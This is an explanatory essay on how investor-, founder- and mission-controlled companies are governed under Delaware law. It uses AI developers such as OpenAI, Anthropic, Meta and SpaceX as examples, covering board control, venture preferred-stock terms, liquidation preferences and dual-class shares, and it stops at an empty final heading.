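# Mission-controlled, founder-controlled and investor-controlled companies with safety-relevant missions

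## How a company is controlled, and what a safety mission changes

Some companies make products that could seriously harm people who never bought them, and promise to put safety, or the public good more broadly, ahead of profit when the two conflict. The best-known current cases are OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's made a comparable promise about social causes long before either existed. The strength of such a promise depends on who can enforce it, and in a company that is ultimately whoever can replace the board of directors. The founders, the investors, or a body bound to the mission may hold that power. All of these arrangements rely on ordinary tools of company law.

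### Shares, directors and duties

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and owe debts in its own name. People invest in it by buying shares, which usually carry a vote and a claim on part of the profits. Its founding document, the certificate of incorporation (commonly called the charter), creates the classes of shares and sets the rights of each. Most large American companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most.

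Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's board, rather than its shareholders, manages the business or directs those who do. The board hires and dismisses the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, and the officers hire everybody else. A shareholder who thinks a product is dangerous can vote for different directors but cannot order the chief executive to withdraw it.

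Shareholders normally elect directors once a year. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the provisions that follow it, each share has one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. If the board delays the annual meeting too long, any shareholder can ask a court to order one. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director, with or without a reason.

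The removal rule has exceptions. If a charter splits the board into groups with staggered three-year terms, shareholders usually need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director, and a challenger who wants most of the seats must win at two annual meetings. A charter can also let one class of shares elect its own directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, even if the holders of all other shares vote for removal.

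A director owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is an obligation to use power for someone else's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not using the post for private gain, and not breaking the law even when that would be profitable. Care means getting the important facts before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess an honest and informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. This gives directors a lot of discretion, and how they use it is likely to depend on who can vote them out.

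### Votes and profits

Lawyers and economists call the power to vote and veto *control rights*, and the claim on profits and sale proceeds *cash-flow rights*. By default, each share carries both, but the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* allows a company to issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights.

A hypothetical company has 100 shares, five directors and a yearly profit of $1 million. Investors own 90 shares and the founder owns 10. With one vote per share, the investors have 90% of the votes, choose all five directors and receive 90% of the profit. If the charter instead gives each of the founder's shares ten votes, the founder has 100 votes to the investors' 90 and chooses the whole board, but still receives only $100,000 of the profit, while the investors receive $900,000.

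Or suppose every share goes back to one vote, except for one share that the founder gives up and the company reissues to a trust. That share has no claim on profit, but it lets the trust elect three of the five directors, a majority of the board. All the profit goes to the holders of the other 99 shares.

The split also determines who pays for caution. If the board delays a product on safety grounds and gives up $200,000, the founder in the ten-vote version loses $20,000 and the investors lose $180,000. The trust in the other version loses nothing. A controller with a small stake in the profits therefore loses little by being careful, which is why the device appeals to a company with a mission. But such a controller also loses little by being vain or stubborn, since spending $200,000 on a pet project costs the founder the same $20,000.

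### One test for three models

The simplest way to classify a company is to ask who could replace a majority of its directors against the wishes of everybody else. A majority is enough because boards normally decide by majority vote. (A Delaware charter can give some directors more votes than others, in which case the votes count and not the heads.)

In an *investor-controlled company*, the people who supplied capital for a return can do this. In a *founder-controlled company*, the founders can, because they hold most of the votes, usually with far less than half of the shares by value. In a *mission-controlled company*, the power lies with a body that is bound to a stated purpose and that investors do not choose.

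| Company | Model | Who can replace most of the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Investor-controlled | Its ordinary shareholders, at one vote per share |
| Meta | Founder-controlled | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| OpenAI | Mission-controlled | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Mission-controlled, with a large founder vote | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, unless shareholders override it |

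Microsoft, a Washington State company, is close to the textbook default. At Meta, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity but had what a Delaware judge called "hard majority control" (Laster, 2024, in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*). At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company (Fried and Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

Anthropic is a hybrid, and its label in the table is debatable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, explains that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate company belonging to the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share carries any claim on profit, so control rights are completely separate from cash-flow rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class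 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust's control of the board depends on the consent of those two groups.

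The test is also stricter than everyday usage. Under Delaware law, a "controlling stockholder" is anyone with most of the votes or the right to choose most of the board. The term also covers a person who has at least a third of the votes and manages the business, and so holds power equivalent to a majority owner's. A founder and chief executive with 35% of the votes fails the strict test because the other shareholders could in principle combine to outvote them, though in practice they may never manage to.

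### Why a safety mission strains the ordinary arrangement

Giving shareholders the vote makes sense because they gain when the company is run well and lose when it is run badly. Staff, suppliers and lenders have contracts that fix what the company owes them, while shareholders get whatever remains. This reasoning works reasonably well when the company's costs fall on people who have agreed to them, but it fails when they fall on outsiders, which economists call an *externality*. Laster gives the standard example of a factory that can choose between a clean process and a cheaper, dirtier one. The owners keep all the savings from the dirtier process, but most of the smoke affects other people.

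A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap can be. A company worth $100 million is about to release a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders, so the expected damage is $5 million. A delay that removed the danger would cost $1 million in profit, which would be clearly worthwhile for society. But even if the victims sued and won everything, the company could pay them no more than the $100 million it is worth. The shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is therefore $100,000, a tenth of the cost of the delay. The threat of lawsuits is much less effective at preventing enormous harms than moderate ones.

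When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it defended the design by arguing that the general public cannot bargain with a company over the costs it imposes, as customers, workers and suppliers can. It argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less the usual rules of corporate governance will serve people who have no contract with the company, and it expected the externalities of AI to be larger than any before.

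One reply is that harm to society also hurts many shareholders. Large funds own a slice of nearly every company, so damage that one firm does to the wider economy can lower the value of their other holdings. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued on this basis. He argued that Meta's directors owed a duty to shareholders as owners of the whole market, and had breached it by pursuing user engagement at society's expense. The court dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in the directors' own company. Laster also doubted that the alternative would be better, citing a concern from the academic literature that directors who served the whole portfolio might limit output and raise prices in step with competitors, which would benefit the funds but hurt the public.

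In the decision, Laster accepted that directors can and should weigh their company's effects on society, because a company whose conduct makes it a pariah will not create lasting value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the case, goes somewhat further, arguing that a board may give up profit to avoid externalities, provided the shareholders acquiesce. On either view, a court will permit a good deal of caution but compel almost none beyond obedience to the law, so it matters a great deal who controls the board. Control would matter less if regulation limited these harms, which was Laster's preferred remedy, but Anthropic said in 2023 that the law had not caught up with AI.

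A second difficulty is that nobody can measure the benefit of caution with any confidence. The next quarter's accounts show what a delay cost, but not the disaster it may have prevented. If the odds in the example above were one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the expected damage would fall to $500,000 and the $1 million delay would look wasteful. For a new kind of product, no one can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Honest directors could decide either way, the business judgment rule would protect them in both cases, and the interests of whoever appointed them may well determine which they choose.

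A charter can only partly specify in advance when profit must give way to the mission. It can require consent for the sale of the company, for example, or for a change of its stated purpose. But a rule that forbids release after a failed safety test needs a definition of the test, a pass mark, someone to run it, and a provision for what happens if a competitor releases a similar product anyway. A precise rule will also go out of date as the technology changes, and a vague one such as "act responsibly" leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. Economists call an agreement that cannot cover every case an *incomplete contract*. The important term in such a contract is the one that settles who decides the cases left open. In a company, the board normally decides them, subject to the person who can replace the board.

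Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that it designed its trust with extreme events in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic did not think this legal form was enough by itself, because it allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public.

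### Two questions for any controller

A company's controller answers to the people who can remove it, sue it or inspect the company's records. In an investor-controlled company, the directors answer to shareholders, who have all three powers, although the Delaware Code limits inspection to purposes reasonably related to a shareholder's interest as a shareholder. A neighbour worried about the company's factory has no right to inspect its records.

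A founder with most of the votes is harder to hold accountable because nobody can outvote them. In Delaware, a controlling shareholder owes damages for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing illegality or improper personal benefit, but not for an honest misjudgment about risk. Fried and Reiter call the people who run the mission bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic "self-appointed mission guardians", since investors do not choose them, and complain that they lack both accountability to investors and any personal incentive to pursue the mission well. These bodies are meant to be independent of investors, but that leaves open who would notice, and who could act, if they did the job badly.

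When safety costs money, the usual worry is that mission guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to favour profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but add that guardians may also do too much and harm both the mission and the investors. Their example from AI is OpenAI, where the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had the legal power to do this, but they could not make the staff stay, and they reversed their decision after some 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

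Investors can exert the same kind of pressure without any votes. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) included the expectation that Anthropic would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. Those investors cannot replace the board, but they can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, and a company that needs their money has to take some account of that.

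## Investor control through preferred shares and the stock market

Investors who control a company can withhold their money and replace its board. They seldom start out with that power. A start-up raises money in rounds, and each round gives a new group of investors shares, a say over the board and vetoes over certain decisions. If the company later sells shares to the public, most of these special rights lapse and control depends on ordinary shareholder votes.

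### A financing round, step by step

Suppose a young AI developer raises $500 million from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups. The investors get 25% of the company, so the deal values it at $2 billion. The founders and staff hold common stock, while the investors take preferred stock, which carries extra rights set out in the company's charter. Lawyers usually adapt these rights from a model charter published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) cites a finding that 85% of the start-up charters filed in 2022 drew on the NVCA model.

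Under the 2023 edition of the NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the preferred holders elect some directors, the common holders elect others, and both groups vote together on the rest. A five-seat board might have two directors elected by each group and one elected jointly. In the joint vote, each preferred share carries as many votes as the common shares it could be converted into, so after this first round the founders and staff have 75% of the votes and choose the fifth director. If two more rounds each sell 25% of the company to new investors, the original holders' share falls to 56% and then to 42%. The investors together can then fill the fifth seat, which makes the company investor-controlled even though no single investor owns a majority.

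The shareholders usually also sign a separate voting agreement. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *GC Primer* (2025), it commits them to elect the board they have negotiated and, in some deals, to vote a certain way on a sale of the company. Under the commitment on a sale, called a *drag-along right*, once the holders named in the agreement approve a sale, everyone else who signed must support it and sell on the same terms. This stops a small shareholder from holding out for a better price, but it also means that an employee who signed has promised in advance not to vote against a sale, even if they think the buyer will be careless with the technology. A founder whose approval is required keeps a veto, so the parties bargain hard over whose approval the agreement requires.

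The investors also get *protective provisions*, clauses that bar the company from certain acts unless a set percentage of the preferred stock consents. The NVCA's model charter covers attempts to:

- wind up, merge or sell the business;
- amend the charter or bylaws (in a milder version, only where the change harms the preferred stock);
- issue shares that rank equal to or above the existing preferred stock;
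- change the number of shares the company may issue;
- pay dividends or buy back shares, with exceptions such as buying out departing staff at cost;
- create or enlarge a share plan for employees;
- borrow more than an agreed amount;
- set up a subsidiary that the company does not wholly own;
- issue cryptocurrency or other digital tokens;
- change the number of directors.

Several items are optional, and some need only the approval of the investors' directors. Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet* says the list is usually short in the earliest rounds and grows as the company raises more money.

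The clauses on this list affect safety indirectly, through the company's financing and structure. None of them covers what the company makes or how dangerous its products are, so investors who thought a release reckless could not use them to stop it. A developer that wants to hold a product back for a year has to keep paying its staff, and it would normally raise the cash by issuing shares or borrowing, both of which may need the investors' consent. A founder who wants to let a trust elect most of the board has to amend the charter, which also needs their consent. A start-up with ordinary venture terms therefore cannot become mission-controlled unless its investors agree.

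A director with a veto over a loan owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, even if one investor chose that director. A shareholder with the same veto may generally consider only its own financial interest, according to the NVCA's drafting notes. The notes also cover what happens when a company ignores a veto. In a 2010 case, *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical*, a Delaware court declined to cancel promissory notes that a company had issued without the required consent, because cancelling them might have bankrupted the company and the investor could be compensated in money. The model charter now includes optional wording that makes such an act void from the start, and Delaware courts have refused to weigh those considerations where a contract contained similar wording. There is even more reason to include it when a mission guardian holds the veto, because a guardian with no financial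 stake has no financial loss that damages could compensate.

Investors can also gain control through a contract with the company, separate from its charter. In the *Moelis* case, a Delaware court held that agreements shifting control to a shareholder conflicted with the board's statutory role, but the legislature then amended the law to override the decision (CLS Blue Sky Blog).

Finally, the investors might pay the $500 million in instalments, or *tranches*, such as $200 million now and $300 million when the company releases its first product. NVCA (2025) added standard terms for tranches to its model documents, and Kapen, in *Milestone Money*, takes the change as a sign of how common they have become. The usual reason for tranches, which Parry includes in an economic model of start-up funding, is to limit investors' losses in case a founder is hiding a failure. The drawback in the same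 model is that some viable start-ups shut down because they cannot become profitable or raise more money before the cash runs out. If the $300 million depends on a release by a certain date, a safety delay puts the money at risk. The parties could make it depend on passing a safety test instead, but they would then have to define the test.

When many investors are competing to fund a company, its founders can bargain away some of these terms. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) reports that investor-friendly vetoes remain the norm in venture financing overall, but that terms tend to spread to other deals once they appear in enough high-profile ones.

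### Who is paid first

Preferred stock usually carries a *liquidation preference*, a right to be paid before the common holders when the company is sold or wound up. In the example, the preference is "1x non-participating". "1x" means that the investors can take back the $500 million they invested, and "non-participating" means that they must choose between this sum and 25% of the proceeds. Weiss describes these terms as a market standard.

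If the company is sold for $600 million, a 25% share would be worth $150 million. The investors therefore take their $500 million instead, and the holders of the other 75% divide the remaining $100 million.

| Sale price | Investors receive | Everyone else receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing |
| $600 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
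| $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |

Between $500 million and $2 billion, every extra dollar goes to the founders and staff, and the investors gain nothing from a better price. Only above $2 billion is it worth their while to give up the preference and take a quarter of the whole. (Participating preferred stock is more generous. At $600 million its holders would take $500 million and then a quarter of the remaining $100 million, for a total of $525 million.)

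This can set the two groups against each other when safety requires a delay. Suppose the company has an offer of $600 million today. It could instead spend a year removing a danger from its product, after which it would have an even chance of being worth $1.5 billion or $200 million. Its average value after the delay would be $850 million, well above the offer. But the investors would want to sell, because they would receive a certain $500 million from the sale and an average of only $350 million from waiting (either $500 million or $200 million). The founders and staff would want to wait, because they would receive $100 million from the sale and an average of $500 million from waiting (either $1 billion or nothing).

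With other numbers, the preference gives investors a reason to favour the riskier choice. Suppose careful development would make the company worth $2.2 billion for certain, while a rushed release has a 10% chance of making it worth $18 billion and a 90% chance of causing an accident that leaves it worth $300 million. Rushing lowers the company's average value to $2.07 billion, but it raises the investors' average from $550 million to $720 million because the preference gives them the whole $300 million after an accident. The common shareholders' average falls from $1.65 billion to $1.35 billion. Whether a liquidation preference encourages caution or haste therefore depends on how the company's likely values compare with the sum the investors are owed.

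### What directors owe the ordinary shareholders

The leading Delaware case on this conflict is *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), which concerned a company that made translation software. Trados took venture money from 2000 onwards, and its investors came to name five of its directors. Revenue rose from $11.3 million in 1999 to $24.8 million in 2003, but that was too slow for the investors. One of their directors told his own firm to expect a "return [of] capital at best". In 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive, began looking for a buyer, and adopted a bonus plan that would pay managers for a sale even if the common shareholders got nothing.

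The buyer, SDL, paid $60 million in 2005. Managers received the first $7.8 million under their bonus plan. The remaining $52.2 million went to the preferred holders, who were entitled to $57.9 million under the charter. The common holders received nothing, but would have received $2.1 million without the bonus plan.

A common shareholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the business going. Laster held that directors must try to maximise the company's value for its *residual claimants*, the common holders, who own whatever is left after the company has met its contractual obligations. The board must honour the preferred holders' special rights, which are contractual, but where it has a choice it should generally put the common holders' interests first. Some scholars had proposed that directors should instead maximise the combined value of both classes. Laster objected that this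 gave no reason to count the preferred holders' contract rights but not those of creditors, employees and customers, and that directors with so many interests to weigh would be less accountable.

The court applied *entire fairness*, the strictest of Delaware's three standards, instead of the lenient business judgment rule, because most of the board had a personal interest in the sale or ties to those who did. The directors therefore had to prove that the deal was fair. They had followed an unfair process, and Laster found some of their testimony less than credible, but they won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, the court accepted an expert valuation of the whole company at $51.9 million, less than the preferred holders were owed.

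The reasoning in *Trados* would favour the hypothetical developer's one-year delay over the $600 million sale, because the delay raises the expected value of the common stock from $100 million to $500 million. A board full of investors would find it hard to justify selling anyway. But the board owes its duty to the common stockholders as investors, so *Trados* would give nobody grounds to demand a delay that protected the public without raising the value of their shares. The remedy is also slow, since the *Trados* judgment came eight years after that company was sold.

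### After the company lists

When a venture-backed company goes public, its preferred stock normally converts into common stock, and the holders lose their liquidation preference, reserved board seats and vetoes. If the company has a single class of shares, any group of shareholders that can assemble a majority of the votes then controls it.

An activist fund tries to assemble a majority of shareholder votes. It buys a few percent of the shares, campaigns publicly for a change of strategy, and asks the other shareholders to elect its candidates to the board. It needs the support of the large institutions, but with that support it can replace the whole board at a single annual meeting unless the directors serve staggered terms. Activists also take an interest in disputes over social missions. Fried and Reiter record that one intervened at Unilever, the listed parent of Ben & Jerry's, during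 its dispute with the subsidiary's independent directors.

A takeover bid appeals directly to shareholders' financial interests, so it can reverse a safety decision even if nobody involved is hostile to safety. For example, a company might have 100 million shares trading at $50 each. The board postpones a product for safety reasons, the market expects lower profits, and the price falls to $40. A bidder who would cancel the delay, and believes this would return the price to $50, offers $47 a share. If the shareholders accept, they gain $700 million, the bidder expects to gain $300 million, and the product is released on the original schedule.

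The directors may resist a takeover, but Delaware courts review their defences under *enhanced scrutiny*, the standard between business judgment and entire fairness. Laster explains in *Trados* that this standard guards against directors who are really protecting their own positions. The directors must show that their motives were proper and that their response was reasonable in relation to a legitimate objective. A board would probably have a good case if it expected a premature launch to bring ruinous lawsuits, and a weaker one if its only argument was that the launch would harm outsiders.

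Shareholders can also put proposals to the annual meeting. Because the law gives management of the business to the board, these are usually requests, often for a report. At Meta's 2022 meeting, for example, shareholders asked for reports on the effects of its advertising policies and on whether its business practices put internal financial returns ahead of healthy social and environmental systems. The board opposed both. At Microsoft and Amazon, every share has one vote, so the percentage in favour of a proposal shows how much of the voted stock supports it. At Meta, the founder's extra votes distort that percentage. Even a majority vote would not normally bind the directors, but they would know that the same shareholders elect them.

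Some proposals go further and call for a listed company, such as Wells Fargo, to become a public benefit corporation. Weiss notes that companies often cite the form's legal uncertainty in reply.

Shareholders have no direct say over a safety policy that management adopts. Microsoft, for example, published a draft code of conduct for its AI models in 2026 and can revise it by itself. Shareholders who disliked a revision could only ask the board to reverse it or vote for other directors. The board could strengthen the code just as easily, and if most shareholders wanted that, no founder or trust could block them.

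### The case for investor control

The main argument for this model is that investors have the votes to remove a bad board. They also have a reason to watch it, because they lose money when directors are lazy, vain or incompetent. Mission guardians, as Fried and Reiter complain, answer to no investor. The Trados board dismissed its chief executive after the company missed budgets and lost more than expected, without having to persuade a founder who held a majority of the votes.

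Existing investors can also restrain waste by vetoing new shares. Weiss gives the example of founders who favour a new investor because it backed their previous company, or who are so anxious to close a deal that they overlook better offers. Preventing waste matters to a safety mission too, because a company that squanders its cash will find it harder to afford a delay. But Weiss points out that an investor might abuse the veto by blocking a good financing round because it wants to lead the round itself.

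A company listed on the stock market has to publish audited accounts and the main risks to its business, which outsiders can read as well as shareholders. The complaint in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the suit by a Meta shareholder described earlier, used such disclosure to compare the $5 billion of safety spending that Meta's board cited with the $44 billion the company spent on buying back its own shares in 2021. But disclosure to investors is about risks to the company, and much of what the public learned about harm to Meta's users came from internal reports that a whistleblower made public. According to the complaint, those reports found that heavier use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls.

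The law doesn't require investor-controlled companies to be reckless either, because the business judgment rule gives directors discretion. Weiss adds that venture investors seldom sue, because a reputation for suing founders would lose them future deals. If that is right, the investors' own goals matter most.

### Would investors choose safety?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare rather than the market value of the shares. Shareholders are also citizens, parents and neighbours, and many would give up some profit to avoid doing harm. In the earlier example, a delay cost $1 million in profit and removed $5 million of expected damage. A saver with a thousandth of one percent of the shares would give up $10 for that delay, and many savers would presumably vote for it. The argument is strongest where shareholders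 are unlikely to be able to undo the harm themselves with the extra profit, as with a large accident. If they could repair the damage afterwards by donating their $10, the company might as well earn the money and let them donate it.

McRitchie's argument about funds that own shares in nearly every company does not depend on altruism. A fund that owns 5% of the company loses $50,000 from the delay. If it also owns 5% of every other listed company, and a fifth of the expected damage would fall on those companies, the delay saves it $50,000 elsewhere and it breaks even. If more than a fifth would fall on them, the fund gains from the delay. The size of its stake cancels out, so the result depends only on how much of the harm falls on other companies in the portfolio. The calculation leaves out damage to the health of people who own no shares and damage to companies that the fund does not own.

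McRitchie suggested piloting the legal duty he had argued for only at companies large enough to affect the whole economy. Meta looked like a good candidate because institutions owned 75% of its publicly traded shares and many of them were legally required to diversify. Under the proposal, directors with most of their wealth in one company would have a conflict of interest and would have to prove in court that their decisions did not harm the economy as a whole. Meta requires its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock, a rule meant to align their interests with those of its shareholders. Laster dismissed the suit but noted that a company can write a duty to diversified investors into its own charter, so boards and shareholders who want such a duty can still adopt it.

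Both arguments depend on the right people voting. Savers mostly own shares through funds, and the fund managers cast the votes. Managers who compete on returns may not vote as their clients would.

The arguments are weaker still before a company goes public, which may be when it makes its most important decisions about safety. Venture funds diversify across start-ups rather than the whole economy, and Weiss stresses that they rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures. A fund that puts equal sums into 20 companies doubles its money if one returns 40 times the investment and the other 19 return nothing. Such a fund can tolerate the ruin of any one company, even by accident, as long as it keeps its chance of a huge success. The pension funds and endowments that supply its money may be invested across the whole economy, but they have no vote in the start-up.

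Weiss is mainly concerned with what these investors can do with staged funding, even at a company they do not control. If an existing investor declines to put in more money, others may take the refusal as a bad sign, which makes the threat of refusal powerful. Weiss imagines a start-up whose controller cares only about the good of society. A safety feature would add 10 units to the product's social value, but the investor threatens to let the company close unless it releases the product at once. If the product is worth 5 units to society without the feature, the controller gives in, because closing the company would provide nothing, and society loses the feature's 10 units. If the product is worth minus 5 without the feature, the controller lets the company close, and society loses the 5 units that a safe version would have provided. The threat changes nothing only if even the safe version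 would do net harm.

The example shows that a well-meaning controller can rationally yield to an investor's threat, but not how often investors make such threats. It assumes that no other funder will step in and that the investor really would write off its stake. Both are more plausible for a start-up nearly out of cash than for a leading AI developer with investors competing to back it. But large developers also depend on conditional funding. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI was contingent on the company changing its structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years.

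## Founder control through super-voting shares

A founder who needs investors' money but does not want investors to choose the board can sell them shares with fewer votes than the founder's own. In the usual version of this *dual-class* structure, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founder keeps Class B shares with ten. Unless the founder supports it, a takeover bid or activist campaign that would succeed at an investor-controlled company fails.

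The founder has to arrange super-voting shares before the company lists. Since 1994, the American exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of stock but have not let listed companies reduce their existing shareholders' votes, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a research survey by Adams and Ferreira (2026).

### How few shares a founder needs

Suppose the founder owns a fraction *f* of the equity and each of those shares carries *k* votes, while every other share carries one. The founder has *kf* votes against 1 − *f* for everybody else, and so holds a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* > 1/(*k* + 1).

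| Votes per founder share | Equity the founder must exceed to keep a majority |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Super-voting shares most commonly carry ten times as many votes as ordinary shares. Renaissance Capital, which tracks new listings, reports a ratio of 30 to 1 at the software company Navan and 100 to 1 at the ticket seller StubHub.

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If they make up a fraction *n* of the equity, the founder needs only (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of the equity. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, non-voting Class C shares are 45% of the total, so the holders of its ten-vote shares need just 5% of the equity. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) points out that this lets the company dilute everyone's ownership every year without changing the distribution of votes.

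A super-voting share normally turns into an ordinary one when its owner sells it. A founder who owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. After selling ten shares, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. Selling one more leaves the founder with 90 of 181 votes, just short of a majority. Issuing shares to raise money also reduces the founder's control. If the founder keeps all 20 shares and the company issues 100 new ordinary ones, the founder has 200 of 380 votes, again 53%. An AI developer that must keep raising money for computing power can therefore end its founder's majority, unless it sells non-voting shares.

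With two founders, a sale by one can give control to the other. If each owns ten of the 100 shares, each has 36% of the votes. When one sells all ten, the other has 100 votes against everyone else's 90 and gains control without buying any shares.

A founder who gives shares away loses their votes only if someone else gets to cast them. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 639,347 shares that belong to Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research charity. Mark Zuckerberg has no financial interest in those shares, but he alone decides how to vote them.

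### Who can remove the founders

In April 2026, Zuckerberg held 13.5% of Meta's shares and 60.8% of the votes. He could sell almost a third of his stake before losing his majority. Meta's board can dismiss him as chief executive, and Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent. If the board did dismiss him, he could vote those directors out, and the other shareholders could not remove him from the board even if they all voted to.

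The founders' control is less secure at Alphabet because they need to vote together to have a majority. Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Neither runs the company, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Together the founders can block the removal of either one as a director, but one of them could join the outside shareholders to remove the other. If Brin sold all his super-voting (Class B) shares, Page's share of the votes would rise only to about 35%, and the remaining Class B holders would lack a majority even if they voted together.

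SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Musk owns about 42% of the equity and controls more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. The charter also protects him by having the Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a preliminary prospectus. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. The board usually keeps formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, even at founder-led companies, as Wang and Binnie of Reuters note.

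This separate vote means that Musk can keep control of the board with far less than 9.1% of the equity. Before the offering he owned 93.6% of the Class B shares, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Shares he sells generally stop being Class B, so he could sell over nine-tenths of his Class B stock and still choose most of the directors, as long as he kept slightly more than the 6.4% that other people held. The trust in the earlier example controlled the board through one share in much the same way, but it had a stated purpose to serve.

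Some founders get comparable terms from venture investors long before their companies go public. According to press reports in 2025, Mira Murati's board vote at Thinking Machines Lab, which she founded after leaving OpenAI, outweighed those of all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 times the ordinary number of votes, and the team had agreed to let Murati cast them. On those terms, the other directors could not dismiss her even unanimously, and the team would need only about 1% of the equity to win a shareholder vote.

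### DeepMind's bid for independence

Founders lose this kind of power when they sell their company. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, but owning the shares gave Google voting control.

According to press reports in 2021, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. One proposal was to adopt the kind of legal structure that nonprofit groups use, based on the argument that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

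DeepMind's leaders had rare expertise that gave them some bargaining power, but they depended on Alphabet for money and computing power and had no votes to withhold. They could gain independence only if Alphabet voluntarily gave up control of an expensive laboratory. The founders probably had a better chance of securing independence before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign.

### What a founder can do with the votes

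The economic argument for founder control is that it lets managers be patient. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) in which a manager chooses between a project whose quality soon becomes clear and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. With one vote per share, disappointing early results may set off a fight for control, which tempts the manager to choose the first project. In the model, extra votes remove that threat but also let an untalented manager shirk.

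A safety delay, like a slow project, costs money at once, and its benefit may never be visible. A founder with a majority of the votes can still choose the delay, even if every other shareholder objects. Shareholders who proposed equal voting rights at Meta in 2026 said that alarm about its AI spending had wiped $214 billion off its market value in October 2025. Zuckerberg did not need their approval to continue. He was using his control to build AI faster, but the same votes would let him hold back a dangerous model.

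Musk has defended founder control on similar grounds. Tesla has a single class of shares, and in 2025 he said he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" there if shareholders could oust him on the recommendation of the firms that advise them how to vote. The argument is convincing only to people who trust Musk with the robots more than they trust Tesla's shareholders.

A founder with voting control is also not obliged to keep to the mission. Under Musk, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation. In April 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, criticised Meta for rolling back major moderation policies "hastily". Meta's other shareholders could not have outvoted Zuckerberg to stop the rollback.

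Caution costs a founder less money when their stake is small, but the loss can still be large. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2026, so a delay that cut its value by 1% would cost Zuckerberg about $2 billion. There is also some evidence that a small stake can encourage waste. A 2009 study by Masulis, Wang and Xie, which Adams and Ferreira review, examined 503 dual-class companies. The more insiders' votes exceeded their claim on profits, the more the chief executive earned and the worse the market received the company's acquisitions. This is a correlation, and the study did not separate the effect of having many votes from that of having few shares.

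### What happens to shareholders' money

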